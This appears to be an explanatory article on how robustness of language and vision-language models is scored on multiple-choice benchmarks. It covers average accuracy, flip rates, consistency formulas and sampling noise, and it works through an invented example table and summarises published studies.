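# Average accuracy and consistency as measures of robustness on multiple-choice and vision-language benchmarks

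## How robustness is scored on multiple-choice benchmarks

A model is robust if its answers stay the same when the input changes in ways that should not matter. To test this, evaluators score the model again after applying a perturbation, a change to the benchmark's inputs that does not alter the right answers. The perturbation may be a new order of the answer options on a text benchmark, or blur, noise or lower resolution on a benchmark with pictures. Reports of such tests usually give a single average, either of the model's accuracy over all versions of the test or of the rate at which its answers agree with one another. Whether that average can show that a model is robust depends on what goes into it, starting with a single response to a single question.

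A multiple-choice benchmark is a fixed set of questions, each with a short list of options, one of which is correct. MMLU, for example, has about 14,000 questions with four options each, covering 57 subjects from abstract algebra to professional law. Its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, has up to ten options per question. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) call this format one of the most widely used for evaluating language models. It is also used for vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. One benchmark for these models is *MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023), where each item consists of an image, a question, two to four choices and the correct answer. One item pairs a picture of apples with the question of how many there are and the choices 4, 3, 2 and 1.

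### From a response to a letter

The evaluator first has to turn the model's output into a choice. The method that takes the least compute doesn't use a written answer. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the evaluator can compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D at the start of the answer and record the letter with the highest. Zong, Yu and colleagues (2023) scored language and vision-language models this way in *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model with Embarrassingly Simple Permutations*, and Ok, Park and Lee (2026) did so for 41 openly available models in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*. The recorded letter may differ from the one the model would have gone on to write. Wang, Ma and colleagues point out in *My Answer is C* that a response can open with "Sure" or a refusal, in which case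 the first token is weak evidence of the final answer.

The alternative is to let the model write a response and then search the text for a letter. MMLU-Pro's scoring code looks for the words "answer is" followed by a letter from A to J. According to *ABCD* (2026), most models' outputs match a rule of this kind more than 95% of the time, but the rate for two DeepSeek models was only about 70 to 80%. If no match is found, MMLU-Pro's procedure can end in a random choice. *Promptception* (2025) passes unmatched responses to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, which infers the intended option. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) runs five text patterns and then GPT-4o mini on every response, and uses the pattern's result only when GPT-4o mini returns nothing.

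The method used to extract answers from a model's output can change its score substantially. On MMBench's development questions, Liu and colleagues found that matching rules recovered a choice from only 64.8% of the outputs of VisualGLM-6B, a small vision-language model. Its accuracy was 39.9% with these rules and rose by 23.2 points when a language model extracted the answers instead. For GeminiProVision, where the rules worked 97.5% of the time, the gain was 0.8 points. A weak extractor can also make a model look less robust than it is. If a rule can read a response under one option order but not under another, the test records a changed answer even though both responses may have named the same option. Choosing a random option when extraction fails makes this worse, since two random picks from ten options disagree 90% of the time.

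### The question-by-condition table

Every score discussed here is computed from a table with one row per question and one column per condition, or version of the test. Each cell records which option the model chose and whether it was correct. The table below shows an invented model's answers to four questions under four option orders. Order 1 is the original. Each later order moves every option in the previous one down one letter, with the last option moving to A, so each option appears once at each letter across the four orders.

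| Question | Options in order 1 (correct one in bold) | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Capital of Australia | Sydney, **Canberra**, Perth, Hobart | B Canberra ✓ | C Canberra ✓ | D Canberra ✓ | A Canberra ✓ | 4 of 4 |
| 2. Planet with the shortest year | Venus, Mars, **Mercury**, Earth | A Venus ✗ | B Venus ✗ | C Venus ✗ | D Venus ✗ | 0 of 4 |
| 3. Most common gas in air | **Nitrogen**, Oxygen, Argon, Carbon dioxide | A Nitrogen ✓ | A Carbon dioxide ✗ | A Argon ✗ | A Oxygen ✗ | 1 of 4 |
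| 4. Author of *Middlemarch* | Austen, **Eliot**, Hardy, Brontë | A Austen ✗ | C Eliot ✓ | C Austen ✗ | A Eliot ✓ | 2 of 4 |
| Accuracy | | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 44% |

**Average accuracy** is the share of correct answers across all questions and conditions. It equals the sum of all a(q, m) divided by N × M, where N is the number of questions, M is the number of conditions, and a(q, m) is 1 if question q is answered correctly under condition m and 0 otherwise. Here that is 7 of 16, or 44%. Testing only the original order would give 50%.

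**Accuracy drop** is the accuracy in the original condition minus the accuracy in a changed one. It is zero for order 2, 25 points for order 3 and zero for order 4, an average of 8.3 points. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) uses the same subtraction for images. The original condition is the clean picture, and each changed condition is one corruption at one severity, which gives 133 changed conditions for every model.

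A **flip** is a change in the content of the chosen option between conditions, regardless of its letter. Question 1 has no flips even though the model picks a different letter every time, because its answer stays the same. On question 3, the model picks A every time but gives four different answers, so its answer flips. The flip rate is the share of questions whose answer flips at least once, here two of four, or 50%. Ok and colleagues use this definition and can compute the rate without knowing the correct answers, because they compare the model's choices only with one another.

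**Consistency** is how often the model gives the same answer across conditions, right or wrong. *SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) calculates, for each question, the share of pairs of conditions in which the two answers agree, then averages that share over all questions. The four orders in the table make six pairs. The answers to questions 1 and 2 agree in all six pairs, those to question 3 in none and those to question 4 in two, so consistency is (1 + 1 + 0 + 1/3) / 4, or 58%. Other studies use other formulas, and one minus the flip rate would give 50% from the same table.

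Ok and colleagues show that a model's accuracies under any two orders can differ by no more than its flip rate, because a question that never flips is either right in both orders or wrong in both. The invented model's flip rate of 50% therefore limits the gap between any two orders to 50 points, and its largest gap is 25. The flip rate can be high even when accuracy doesn't change. Between orders 1 and 2, the model's accuracy stays at 50% while the answers to half the questions change.

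### Averaging by condition, by question and by group

Averaging down each column gives 50%, 50%, 25% and 50%. These averages show that order 3 is the hardest, but not which questions the model missed. Orders 1 and 2 both score 50%, although the model got the nitrogen question right in one and the George Eliot question right in the other. Column averages are still useful for checking whether results depend on option order. On MMLU-Pro, Nalbandyan and colleagues compared the 405-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama-3.1. Depending on the option order, the larger model led by one point (70.5% against 69.5%) or by twelve (75% against 63%).

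Averaging along each row gives a separate score for each question but does not record which conditions led to correct answers. The scores of 4, 0, 1 and 2 out of 4 distinguish questions the model always gets right, questions it always gets wrong, and questions it gets right only under some conditions. They do not show that the model got question 3 right only when nitrogen was option A.

A stricter way to score the rows gives credit only for questions answered correctly in every condition. Liu and colleagues use this method in MMBench, where they call it CircularEval and rotate the options as in the table above. In their apple example, the model answers correctly in three of the four rotations and scores zero, whereas averaging would give it 75% for that item. The invented model in the table answers only question 1 correctly in every condition, so its strict score is 25%.

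Zong and colleagues tested each question with every possible order of the options, stopping at the first wrong answer, so a question counted as correct only if the model got it right in every order. This lowered the accuracy of LLaVA-v1.5-13B, an open vision-language model, from 72.3% to 58.4% on the picture benchmark MMBench and from 61.5% to 19.0% on another, SEED-Bench. The 19.0% score is poor but well above chance, although Zong and colleagues mark it as below. They use a chance level of 25%, which is the probability of guessing a four-option question correctly once. A guesser would almost never get the same question right in all 24 orders, so chance on the strict score is practically zero.

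The remaining choice is to average over groups of questions. In the invented table, the two science questions have 1 right answer in 8 cells and the other two have 6 in 8, a difference that the overall accuracy of 44% doesn't show. The flip rate doesn't show it either, because it is 50% for both groups. A group average can also hide differences, since the science figure combines a model that always answers Venus with one that always answers A.

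The cells can also be grouped by the letter of the correct option instead of by subject. This gives three right out of four at A, one at B, two at C and one at D. RStd is the standard deviation of these accuracies across letters.

### Where these tests came from

Computer vision had benchmarks of this kind before language models did. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption, including motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five severities each to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard test for image classifiers. The paper defines corruption robustness as average accuracy over the corruptions and distinguishes it from adversarial robustness, which is the worst result over small changes tailored to the classifier.

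Mean corruption error summarizes a classifier's errors across 15 corruptions. For each corruption, the classifier's error rates at five severities are added up and divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network, so that corruptions that are hard for every classifier don't dominate the score. The score is the average of the 15 ratios, written as a percentage. AlexNet therefore scores 100, while ResNet-50 scored 76.7, with ratios from 57 for brightness to 89 for glass blur.

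Hendrycks and Dietterich also computed a relative version that first subtracts each network's error on clean images, so it measures how much the error rises under corruption. By that measure they found negligible progress from AlexNet to ResNet. The newer networks made fewer errors on corrupted images largely because they made fewer errors on all images. A companion dataset, ImageNet-P, contains short sequences of slightly altered frames. They used it to compute an early flip measure, the probability that the predicted class changes from one frame to the next (for noise, from the clean frame to a noisy one). This measure differs from the flip rate defined above because it counts pairs of frames.

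The option-order findings followed in 2023 and 2024. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT on five sets of questions and reported gaps of roughly 13 to 75 points. On a logical deduction task, GPT-4 scored 92.3% in the usual order, and reordering could lower that by 8.1 points or raise it by 5.0. The gaps are large partly because the two researchers used the right answers to look for the orderings that helped and hurt most. On the invented table, picking the best order for each question separately gives 75% and picking the worst gives 25%, a gap of 50 points, while no two columns differ by more than 25. Such a gap is an upper limit on the effect of reordering and overstates the effect of a random reshuffle.

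Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, tested ten open models on two random shuffles that kept the labels A to D in place and moved the option texts. Their score counts a question only if the model gets it right in both the original and the shuffled version, averaged over the two shuffles. All ten models scored below their original accuracy. The instruction-tuned Llama-3 70B fell from 80.3% to 75.3%, and Gemma 7B from 51.7% to 38.0%. Some fall is almost certain under this rule, because a question that goes from wrong to right earns nothing, so the score can never exceed the original accuracy. With order 1 as the original, the invented model would score 25%, although its accuracy in the three other orders averages 42%. The scores are still useful for measuring how often a model loses a right answer. Gemma 7B, for example, failed to repeat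 about a quarter of its right answers after a shuffle.

Newer models are more robust than the ones in these results. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed the correct MMLU answer at each letter in turn and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst letters. When the prompt asked for a direct answer and gave no examples, the gap was 15.3 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. DeepSeek-V4's gap was 8.1 points in that setting and 1.5 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

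With effects this small, an evaluator also needs to know the noise floor, which is how often a model's answers change when the input stays the same. Ok and colleagues measured it on MMLU by sending three closed OpenAI models the same prompt twice. GPT-6.1 Sol changed 1.7% of its answers on a repeat and 1.6% when the options were reordered. GPT-5.6 Terra changed 6.2% and 6.7%. Only GPT-6 Luna changed clearly more answers under reordering (21.0%) than on a repeat (16.8%), and even then most of the changes would have happened without reordering.

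## How gains and losses on single questions cancel in average accuracy

A perturbation can turn some right answers wrong (losses) and some wrong answers right (gains), and average accuracy changes only by the difference between the two. The invented model has one loss and one gain between orders 1 and 2, so its accuracy stays at 50%.

To see this in general, let a be the accuracy before the perturbation, b the accuracy after it, and k the share of questions the model gets right both times. Every question that was right before either stays right or becomes a loss, so a = k + losses. Every question that is right afterwards either was right already or is a gain, so b = k + gains. Subtracting the first equation from the second removes k:

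b − a = gains − losses

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state the same identity for image classifiers in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, calling losses "harmful flips" and gains "corrections". The identity leaves out questions on which the model changes one wrong answer for another. Between orders 3 and 4 of the invented table, the model has one gain and no losses, so its accuracy rises by 25 points. Its flip rate is 50%, because its answer to the nitrogen question also changes, from argon to oxygen, both wrong.

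### How much change two accuracies allow

The share of questions whose correctness changes is gains plus losses. Adding the two equations above gives gains + losses = a + b − 2k. An evaluator who knows only the two accuracies doesn't know k, but k has limits. It can't exceed the smaller of a and b. It can't fall below a + b − 1 either, because two sets of right answers that add up to more than the whole benchmark must overlap, and it can't be negative. Putting these limits into the equation gives the range:

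|b − a| ≤ gains + losses ≤ the smaller of a + b and 2 − a − b

If a model scores 80% on the same questions before and after a change, anywhere from 0 to 40% of the questions may have switched between right and wrong. On 100 questions, the model makes 20 mistakes each time, so the number that switched ranges from 0, if the mistakes are on the same questions, to 40, if the two sets don't overlap. If the two results were independent, about 32 would switch. The range is widest at 50% accuracy, where every question could have switched, and narrows to 0 to 10% at 95% accuracy. An unchanged score is therefore better evidence of stability when the score is high.

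Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) prove these limits on k in *The Illusion of Equivalency* for a model and its quantized version, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits. If both versions are 60% accurate, the share of questions they both answer correctly can be anywhere from 20% to 60%. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that every value between the limits is possible, so the accuracies alone can't narrow the range.

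In real comparisons, correctness often changes on many more questions than the difference in accuracy requires. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 public comparisons of a language model with a compressed version of it on the same questions. Compression changes the model rather than the input, but gains and losses cancel in the same way. The median change in accuracy was 2.2 points, while the median share of questions whose correctness changed was 12.0%. In 145 comparisons the two accuracies were identical, and in 128 of those the models still got different questions right. In the most extreme case, which had 198 questions, the compressed model got 34 wrong that the original got right, and 34 right that the original got wrong. Singh warns that exact ties occur easily with so few questions, and the median share of questions whose correctness changed was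 7.2% among the 145 ties. The comparisons come from leaderboard submissions and one vendor's releases, so they don't show how compression behaves in general.

Rewording questions has a similar effect. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models paraphrases of questions from four benchmarks, with sampling turned off so that answers wouldn't vary by chance. Accuracy usually changed by 0 to 5 points. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, GPT-3.5 scored only half a point higher using its majority result across wordings than using its result on the original wording, even though the two results differed on 16.5% of questions.

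On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy went from 9.1% to 6.8%, and its results differed on 21.8% of questions. At most 15.9% of questions (9.1% + 6.8%) could have switched between correct and not correct, so at least 5.9% must have switched between a wrong answer and no answer, which Faghih and colleagues grade separately.

### The same average over many conditions

An average over many conditions is ambiguous in the same way. In *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks*, Goliakova, Renard and colleagues (2025) give the example of an average accuracy of 0.5 over several option orders. A model can reach this average by getting the same half of the questions right in every order, or by getting each question right in half of the orders.

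These models would behave very differently in use. Suppose there are four answer orders. The first model's correctness is the same in every order. The second model is right in two of the four orders on every question, so its correctness differs in four of the six possible pairs of orders, or two-thirds. Asking several times and taking the most common answer would not improve the first model's accuracy, but it could bring the second's close to 100% if its wrong answers are spread over different options. Goliakova and colleagues propose also reporting worst accuracy, a strict score like MMBench's, which is 50% for the first model and 0% for the second.

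### Meaningless text in front of a question

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, measured gains and losses question by question for eight models. They made a vocabulary of 10,000 random strings of three to eight letters, leaving out any that were common in English, and strung them together into ten texts of 10,000 tokens each. They then put one of these texts before a question as a separate message. A model should ignore the text, since it contains no information.

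The questions came from four benchmarks: 500 from MMLU-Pro, 190 from GPQA (graduate-level science), 500 from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions written by experts) and 500 from SimpleQA. The first two are multiple-choice and the others open-ended. Each model answered every question 20 times without a text and 20 times after one, twice for each of the ten texts. Zhang and colleagues turned the models' reasoning off where they could and otherwise set it as low as possible. Another model, gpt-5.4-mini, graded the answers.

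Let Δ(i) be the model's accuracy on question i with the text minus its accuracy without it. It runs from −1, for a question the model always got right and now never does, to +1. Zhang and colleagues report three scores:

- **Average change** is the mean of Δ(i) over all questions. Gains and losses cancel in it.
- **Instability (INS)** is the mean of |Δ(i)|, the size of each change regardless of direction.
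- **Worst-tail Degradation (WTD)** is the mean of Δ(i) over the tenth of questions that fell furthest, with the sign reversed so that a larger number is worse.

If accuracy rises by 0.5 on two of ten questions, falls by 0.5 on two and stays the same on six, the average change is 0. INS, which averages the sizes of the changes regardless of direction, is 4 × 0.5 / 10 = 0.20. WTD averages the drops on the worst-affected questions. Over the worst tenth, which is one question, WTD is 0.5. Over the worst three-tenths, it is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.33, so a WTD score is hard to interpret without knowing what fraction of questions it covers.

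Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that INS is the mean gain plus the mean loss, both taken over all questions, while the average change is the mean gain minus the mean loss. The mean loss is therefore half the difference between INS and the average change, and the mean gain is half their sum.

Here are six of the 32 results that Zhang and colleagues report, in percentage points, with INS and WTD corrected for sampling noise:

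| Model and benchmark | Accuracy without the text | Average change | INS | WTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4, MMLU-Pro | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| gpt-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Mistral-Large-3, GPQA | 50.7 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | 57.2 | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, SimpleQA | 41.8 | −5.9 | 6.9 | 27.4 |
| gpt-4.1, Humanity's Last Exam | 3.8 | −0.2 | 1.0 | 5.4 |

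The average changes for gpt-5.4 on MMLU-Pro and Mistral-Large-3 on GPQA differ by less than a point, but Mistral-Large-3's INS and WTD are more than twice as high. gpt-5.4 lost about a quarter of its attempts on the 50 MMLU-Pro questions where its accuracy fell most, while Mistral-Large-3 lost more than half on its 19 worst GPQA questions. The estimate from 19 questions is very uncertain, and the two benchmarks differ, but Mistral-Large-3 also did much worse than gpt-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, with an INS of 8.3 and a WTD of 47.3.

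Cancellation isn't always this complete. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average fell by 5.9 points on SimpleQA with an INS of 6.9, so nearly all of its change was loss, which the average already showed. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on GPQA from meaningless text but still lost 21.5 points on its worst tenth. Across all 32 results, Reynolds calculates that the median change in the average was 0.68 points in either direction, while the median INS was 6.78. After correction for sampling noise, the median INS is about 4 points, still roughly six times the median change in the average.

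An improvement can also leave the average unchanged. When Zhang and colleagues asked gpt-4.1 to think step by step on MMLU-Pro, its INS fell from 4.3 to 1.3 and its WTD from 19.7 to 6.4, but its average change stayed at 0.0. More reasoning also helped gpt-5.4, although going from medium to high effort did not lower its WTD further.

### Separating real changes from sampling noise

INS and WTD would be above zero even if the text did nothing. If a model gets a question right half the time, its accuracy on two batches of 20 answers to the same prompt will differ by 12.5 percentage points on average. These chance differences largely cancel in the average change but not in INS, which ignores their direction. WTD selects the questions whose accuracy fell most by chance along with those the text harmed.

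Zhang and colleagues estimate this noise floor from the answers given without the text. For each question, they draw at random from those answers to simulate a baseline and ten text conditions, then compute INS and WTD. They do this 1,000 times and subtract the average result from the observed scores. For gpt-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, the floor was 2.1 for INS and 10.6 for WTD, so subtracting it lowers INS from 6.7 to 4.6 and WTD from 36.8 to 26.2. For the more stable gpt-5.5, the floor made up over half of the observed WTD (10.6 of 20.6 points).

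The correction is rough, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. If the text really lowers a question's accuracy by 60 points, chance may make the measured drop 50 or 70, but these errors average out and add almost nothing to INS, so subtracting the whole floor removes too much.

Their second method uses half of the answers to pick the worst tenth of questions and the other half to measure how far those questions fell, so bad luck in the first half doesn't count towards the score. This gives a WTD of 29.0 for gpt-5.4 on MMLU-Pro and 61.7 for Mistral-Large-3 on GPQA. The WTD from this method is higher than the subtracted version in 31 of the 32 results. If anything it is still too low, because half of the answers won't always identify the questions that were truly worst. The uncorrected 36.8 is too high, so the real figure for gpt-5.4 on these questions is probably between 29 and 37 points.

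Low accuracy can also make a model look stable. On Humanity's Last Exam, gpt-4.1 had an INS of only 1.0, but its accuracy was 3.8%, so its mean loss couldn't exceed 3.8 points. Relative to its accuracy, it lost more there than on MMLU-Pro. By the calculation above, it lost about 0.6 of its 3.8 points on Humanity's Last Exam, or a sixth, and about 2.2 of its 78 points on MMLU-Pro, or 3%. The 0.6-point loss is small enough for noise to matter, but the comparison shows why INS and WTD should be reported with the baseline accuracy. Reynolds adds that a question the model gets wrong every time contributes nothing to any of the three scores, so a perfectly stable model can still have low accuracy.

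### Whether the changes follow a pattern

If the changes were only sampling noise, a repeat of the experiment would affect different questions. To test this, Zhang and colleagues split each model's answers in half and correlated the changes in one half with those in the other. Across the eight models, the correlation averaged 0.73 on MMLU-Pro and 0.50 on Humanity's Last Exam, where it was weakest. The text therefore reliably helps or harms particular questions for each model.

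Different models tend to gain and lose accuracy on different questions. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' changes on single questions averaged 0.00. A typical pair shared about 8 of the 50 questions where accuracy fell furthest, compared with about 5 expected by chance. Noise can't explain the lack of correlation, since Zhang and colleagues calculated that a true correlation of 0.30 would still have measured at least 0.22. An evaluator therefore can't use one model to identify which questions are fragile for another.

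One explanation is that a model's fragile questions are the ones it was already close to getting wrong, so any disturbance can change its answer. One of Zhang and colleagues' examples fits this well. When gpt-5.4 was asked to compute 22 / 2 + 9 without the text, it first chose 19, then worked out 20 in its explanation and changed its choice. With the text, it chose 19 and wrote that 11 + 9 = 19.

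*Exact on Paper* (2026) gives broader support for this explanation. It tested changes to the software that runs a model and measured each answer's margin, which is how much higher the model scored its chosen token than the runner-up. Low margins predicted which graded answers would flip, ranking a randomly chosen flipped answer as more fragile than a randomly chosen stable one 89% of the time. They predicted flips equally well when the only change was restarting the system or reordering the same requests. Answer length alone did almost as well (88%), so the flips may partly reflect how many chances a long answer has to go wrong.

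In Zhang and colleagues' data, closeness to the boundary explains only part of the change. For gpt-5.4, they compared the model's uncertainty on each question without the text (highest when it answered correctly half the time) with the square of its change in accuracy. Using separate answers for the two measurements, they found a correlation of 0.21, which could hardly have been higher than 0.43 because both measurements were noisy. Uncertainty therefore partly predicted which questions would change in accuracy, but gave almost no indication of whether accuracy would rise or fall. Ambiguous wording, as flagged by three other models, predicted neither the size nor the direction of the change.

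They also tested whether a small, equal push on every question could produce the link with uncertainty, since a question at 50% has more room to move than one at 99%. When they simulated this, the correlation stayed between −0.02 and 0.04. The text also partly determined which questions moved. When they replaced the invented words with random tokens, web pages or earlier questions and answers, the changes under different kinds of text had an average correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA.

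Flips near the boundary can also be systematic rather than random. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, added unrelated text to yes-or-no questions about images. On MME, one of their four benchmarks, the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B changed its answer on 9.0% of the questions, and its accuracy rose by 0.1 points. The share of Yes answers fell by 7.9 points, so about 8.5% of questions must have gone from Yes to No and only about 0.5% from No to Yes. Accuracy hardly changed because nearly half of the Yes answers that became No had been right and the rest wrong.

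Wang and colleagues traced this to a simple pattern in the model's probabilities. They define the decision margin as the log-probability of Yes minus that of No, so the model answers Yes when the margin is above zero. With the unrelated text, LLaVA's margin on MME was close to 0.54 times its original value, minus 1.08. A Yes answer therefore stayed Yes only if the original margin was above 2.0, meaning the model had rated Yes more than seven times as likely as No. In a version of the test that introduced the text as a caption possibly related to the image, they fitted this formula on some questions and used it to undo the shift on others. This cut the flip rate on MME from 30.2% to 12.6%, which would not be possible if the changes were random.

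When a model shifts toward one answer, the gains and losses cancel only if the benchmark has the right mix of correct answers. On a set where Yes was always correct, a 7.9-point fall in Yes answers would lower accuracy by 7.9 points. Whether they cancel also depends on the model's mistakes. On the same MME questions, the smaller Qwen2-VL-2B gave 16.8 points fewer Yes answers once the text was added, and its accuracy fell by 10.6 points.

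## What consistency scores measure and what they miss

A consistency score compares a model's answers with one another instead of with the answer key, so newly correct answers don't cancel out newly wrong ones as they do in average accuracy. This makes consistency worth reporting alongside accuracy, but studies use the name for several different calculations. None of them measures whether the stable answers are right, or whether the unstable ones would have changed even if the input had stayed the same.

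### Four formulas

The strictest formula is the flip rate, which Ok and colleagues use and Goliakova and colleagues call the "fluctuation rate". Under this formula, a model that gives the same answer in five orders out of six scores the same on that question as one that gives six different answers.

SCORE (Nalbandyan et al.) defines consistency rate as the share of pairs of answers to the same question that match, so it gives partial credit when only some answers agree. K answers form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and if one answer differs from the rest, only K − 1 of those pairs fail to match.

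Other studies count how often the most common answer to a question occurs and divide by K. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) does this for paraphrased prompts, and *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) does it for all 24 orders of the options in four-option questions.

Consistency can also be measured by comparing each changed version only with the original. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) does this for models that rate the progress of a recorded attempt at a task from 1 to 5. Its flip rate is the share of reworded instructions that turn a success rating under the original wording into a failure rating, or the reverse. This is an average over wordings, so a recording with one contradictory wording in ten contributes only 10%. A separate "score crossing rate" counts every recording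 with at least one contradiction among its wordings, which is much closer to what Ok and colleagues call a flip rate.

The table shows how the four formulas score one question asked with its options in four different orders. X, Y, Z and W stand for the contents of the chosen options.

| Answers in four orders | Any flip | Matching pairs | Share of most common answer | Other orders matching the original |
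|---|---|---|---|---|
| X X X X | no | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| three X, one Y | yes | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67, or 0 if the original gave Y |
| two X, two Y | yes | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| two X, one Y, one Z | yes | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33, or 0 if the original gave Y or Z |
| X, Y, Z, W | yes | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

Three matching answers out of four therefore count as a flip, as 0.5 or as 0.75, depending on the measure. The score in the last column depends on which order is the original. It is 0.67 if the original order gave one of the three matching answers and 0 if it gave the other answer. Averaged over the four possible choices of original, the score is 0.5, the same as the pairwise score. Comparing with the original is thus a noisier way to estimate pairwise agreement, unless the original order is special, for instance because it appeared in the model's training data.

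Across the whole invented table, the four formulas give a consistency of 50%, 58%, 69% and 58%. Formulas differ by similar amounts on real results. Nalbandyan and colleagues asked models the MMLU-Pro questions five times, changing only the random seed. For the 405-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, 83.3% of the pairs of answers matched, but all five answers matched on only 73.4% of the questions. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the figures were 54.4% and 37.9%. A reader who saw 83% in one paper and 73% in another could easily mistake the difference in formula for a difference between models.

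### The number of orders and of options

A flip rate also depends on how many orders the evaluator tries, since adding an order can raise the rate but never lower it. Suppose each call has an independent 5% chance of deviating from the model's usual answer. The chance that at least one of K calls deviates is then 1 − 0.95^K, which is about 10% for two calls, 19% for four, 26% for six and 71% for all 24 orders of a four-option question. Pairwise agreement stays at about 90% for any K.

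Ok and colleagues use one order per option, so a ten-option question gets ten chances to flip and a two-option question gets two. They also show that a model with accuracy A can have a flip rate of at most K(1 − A) on questions with K options. Every question that flips has at least one wrong answer among its K answers, so the number of flipping questions can't exceed the total number of wrong answers. At 95% accuracy, the limit is 20% on four-option questions and 50% on ten-option ones.

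Longer lists of options produce more flips even when the number of orders is fixed. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) compared each question's original order with a single shuffled one and varied the number of options from 2 to 20. Even with the more stable of its two answering methods, the flip rate rose from 0.3% to 10.3% in one case and from 0.7% to 11.3% in another. The paper attributes this to the model becoming less certain as options are added, which makes order matter more. Flip rates from benchmarks with different numbers of options are therefore not comparable, even if the same number of orders was tested.

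### Stable errors

A model that always gives the same wrong answer is perfectly consistent under all four formulas. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case. The researchers altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or a fifth leg to a dog, and asked vision-language models to count the stripes or legs. Five leading models of the time answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly but averaged 17.05% accuracy on the altered ones, where about three-quarters of their answers were the usual number.

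Vo and colleagues then ran the benchmark five times on two of these models, OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. The most common answer to a question made up 92.79% of the five answers on average, while mean accuracy was 17.89%. At least one of the five answers was right on 26.55% of questions, so all five were wrong on the other 73%. Sonnet was more consistent than o4-mini (94.75% against 90.82%) but less accurate (16.23% against 19.54%).

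The 92.79% comes from repeating identical inputs, so it measures stability without any perturbation. Vo and colleagues designed the pictures to provoke one particular mistake, which makes stable errors much more common than on an ordinary benchmark. Newer models do better at the task, and GPT-5 reached 30.72% in the same paper.

Ordinary benchmarks show a milder form of the same problem. When Nalbandyan and colleagues reordered the options of MMLU-Pro, Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B both had a consistency rate of 76%, but Llama-3.1's mean accuracy was 9.6 points higher. In the test with five random seeds, the smallest model, Qwen-2 7B, had the highest consistency on MMLU-Pro (92.5%) despite its low accuracy.

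Nalbandyan and colleagues say that, of two models with similar accuracy, the one that repeats its mistakes is arguably preferable. An evaluator can find a repeated mistake in one pass and warn users about it, but a majority vote can't correct it. Their argument applies only to models whose accuracy is already known to be similar, so it doesn't justify reporting consistency alone.

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured how many of a model's errors are stable. They took 200 questions from each of four finance sets, three of them multiple-choice professional exams. They changed each question in up to ten ways and made three variants for each kind of change. The changes included reordering the options, paraphrasing, translating and adding irrelevant text. They tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 and gave each group of answers a consistency score from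 0 to 1, based on its entropy (spread).

Of 23,170 cases, 89.7% had a consistency of at least 0.8. The model was wrong in 5.8% of these and in 33.7% of the rest, so consistency did help predict correctness. But the consistent group was so large that it still contained 60% of all the errors (1,213 of 2,014). In 77.7% of those 1,213 cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to all three variants, and it did so in every case where the change was a new option order. Keeping only the consistent answers would have lowered the error rate by about a third, from 8.7% to 5.8%.

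Checking one model against another would help less than if their errors were independent. Both models were consistently wrong on 159 of the 4,264 cases that both answered, about 3.5 times as many as independent errors would produce. Part of this overlap is presumably due to questions that are hard for any model. One of the ten changes also reverses the meaning of the question, which changes the right answer, so it isn't a perturbation in the usual sense.

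Stable errors can also make a remedy look better than it is. Ok and colleagues tested a method that asks each question with its options in one order and then in reverse, and picks the option whose two probabilities have the highest product. It cut the number of questions whose answers changed with option order by about a third, but partly because the model now chose the same wrong option in every order on questions it had sometimes answered correctly. The flip rate counts these questions as improvements.

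### Flips that reordering did not cause

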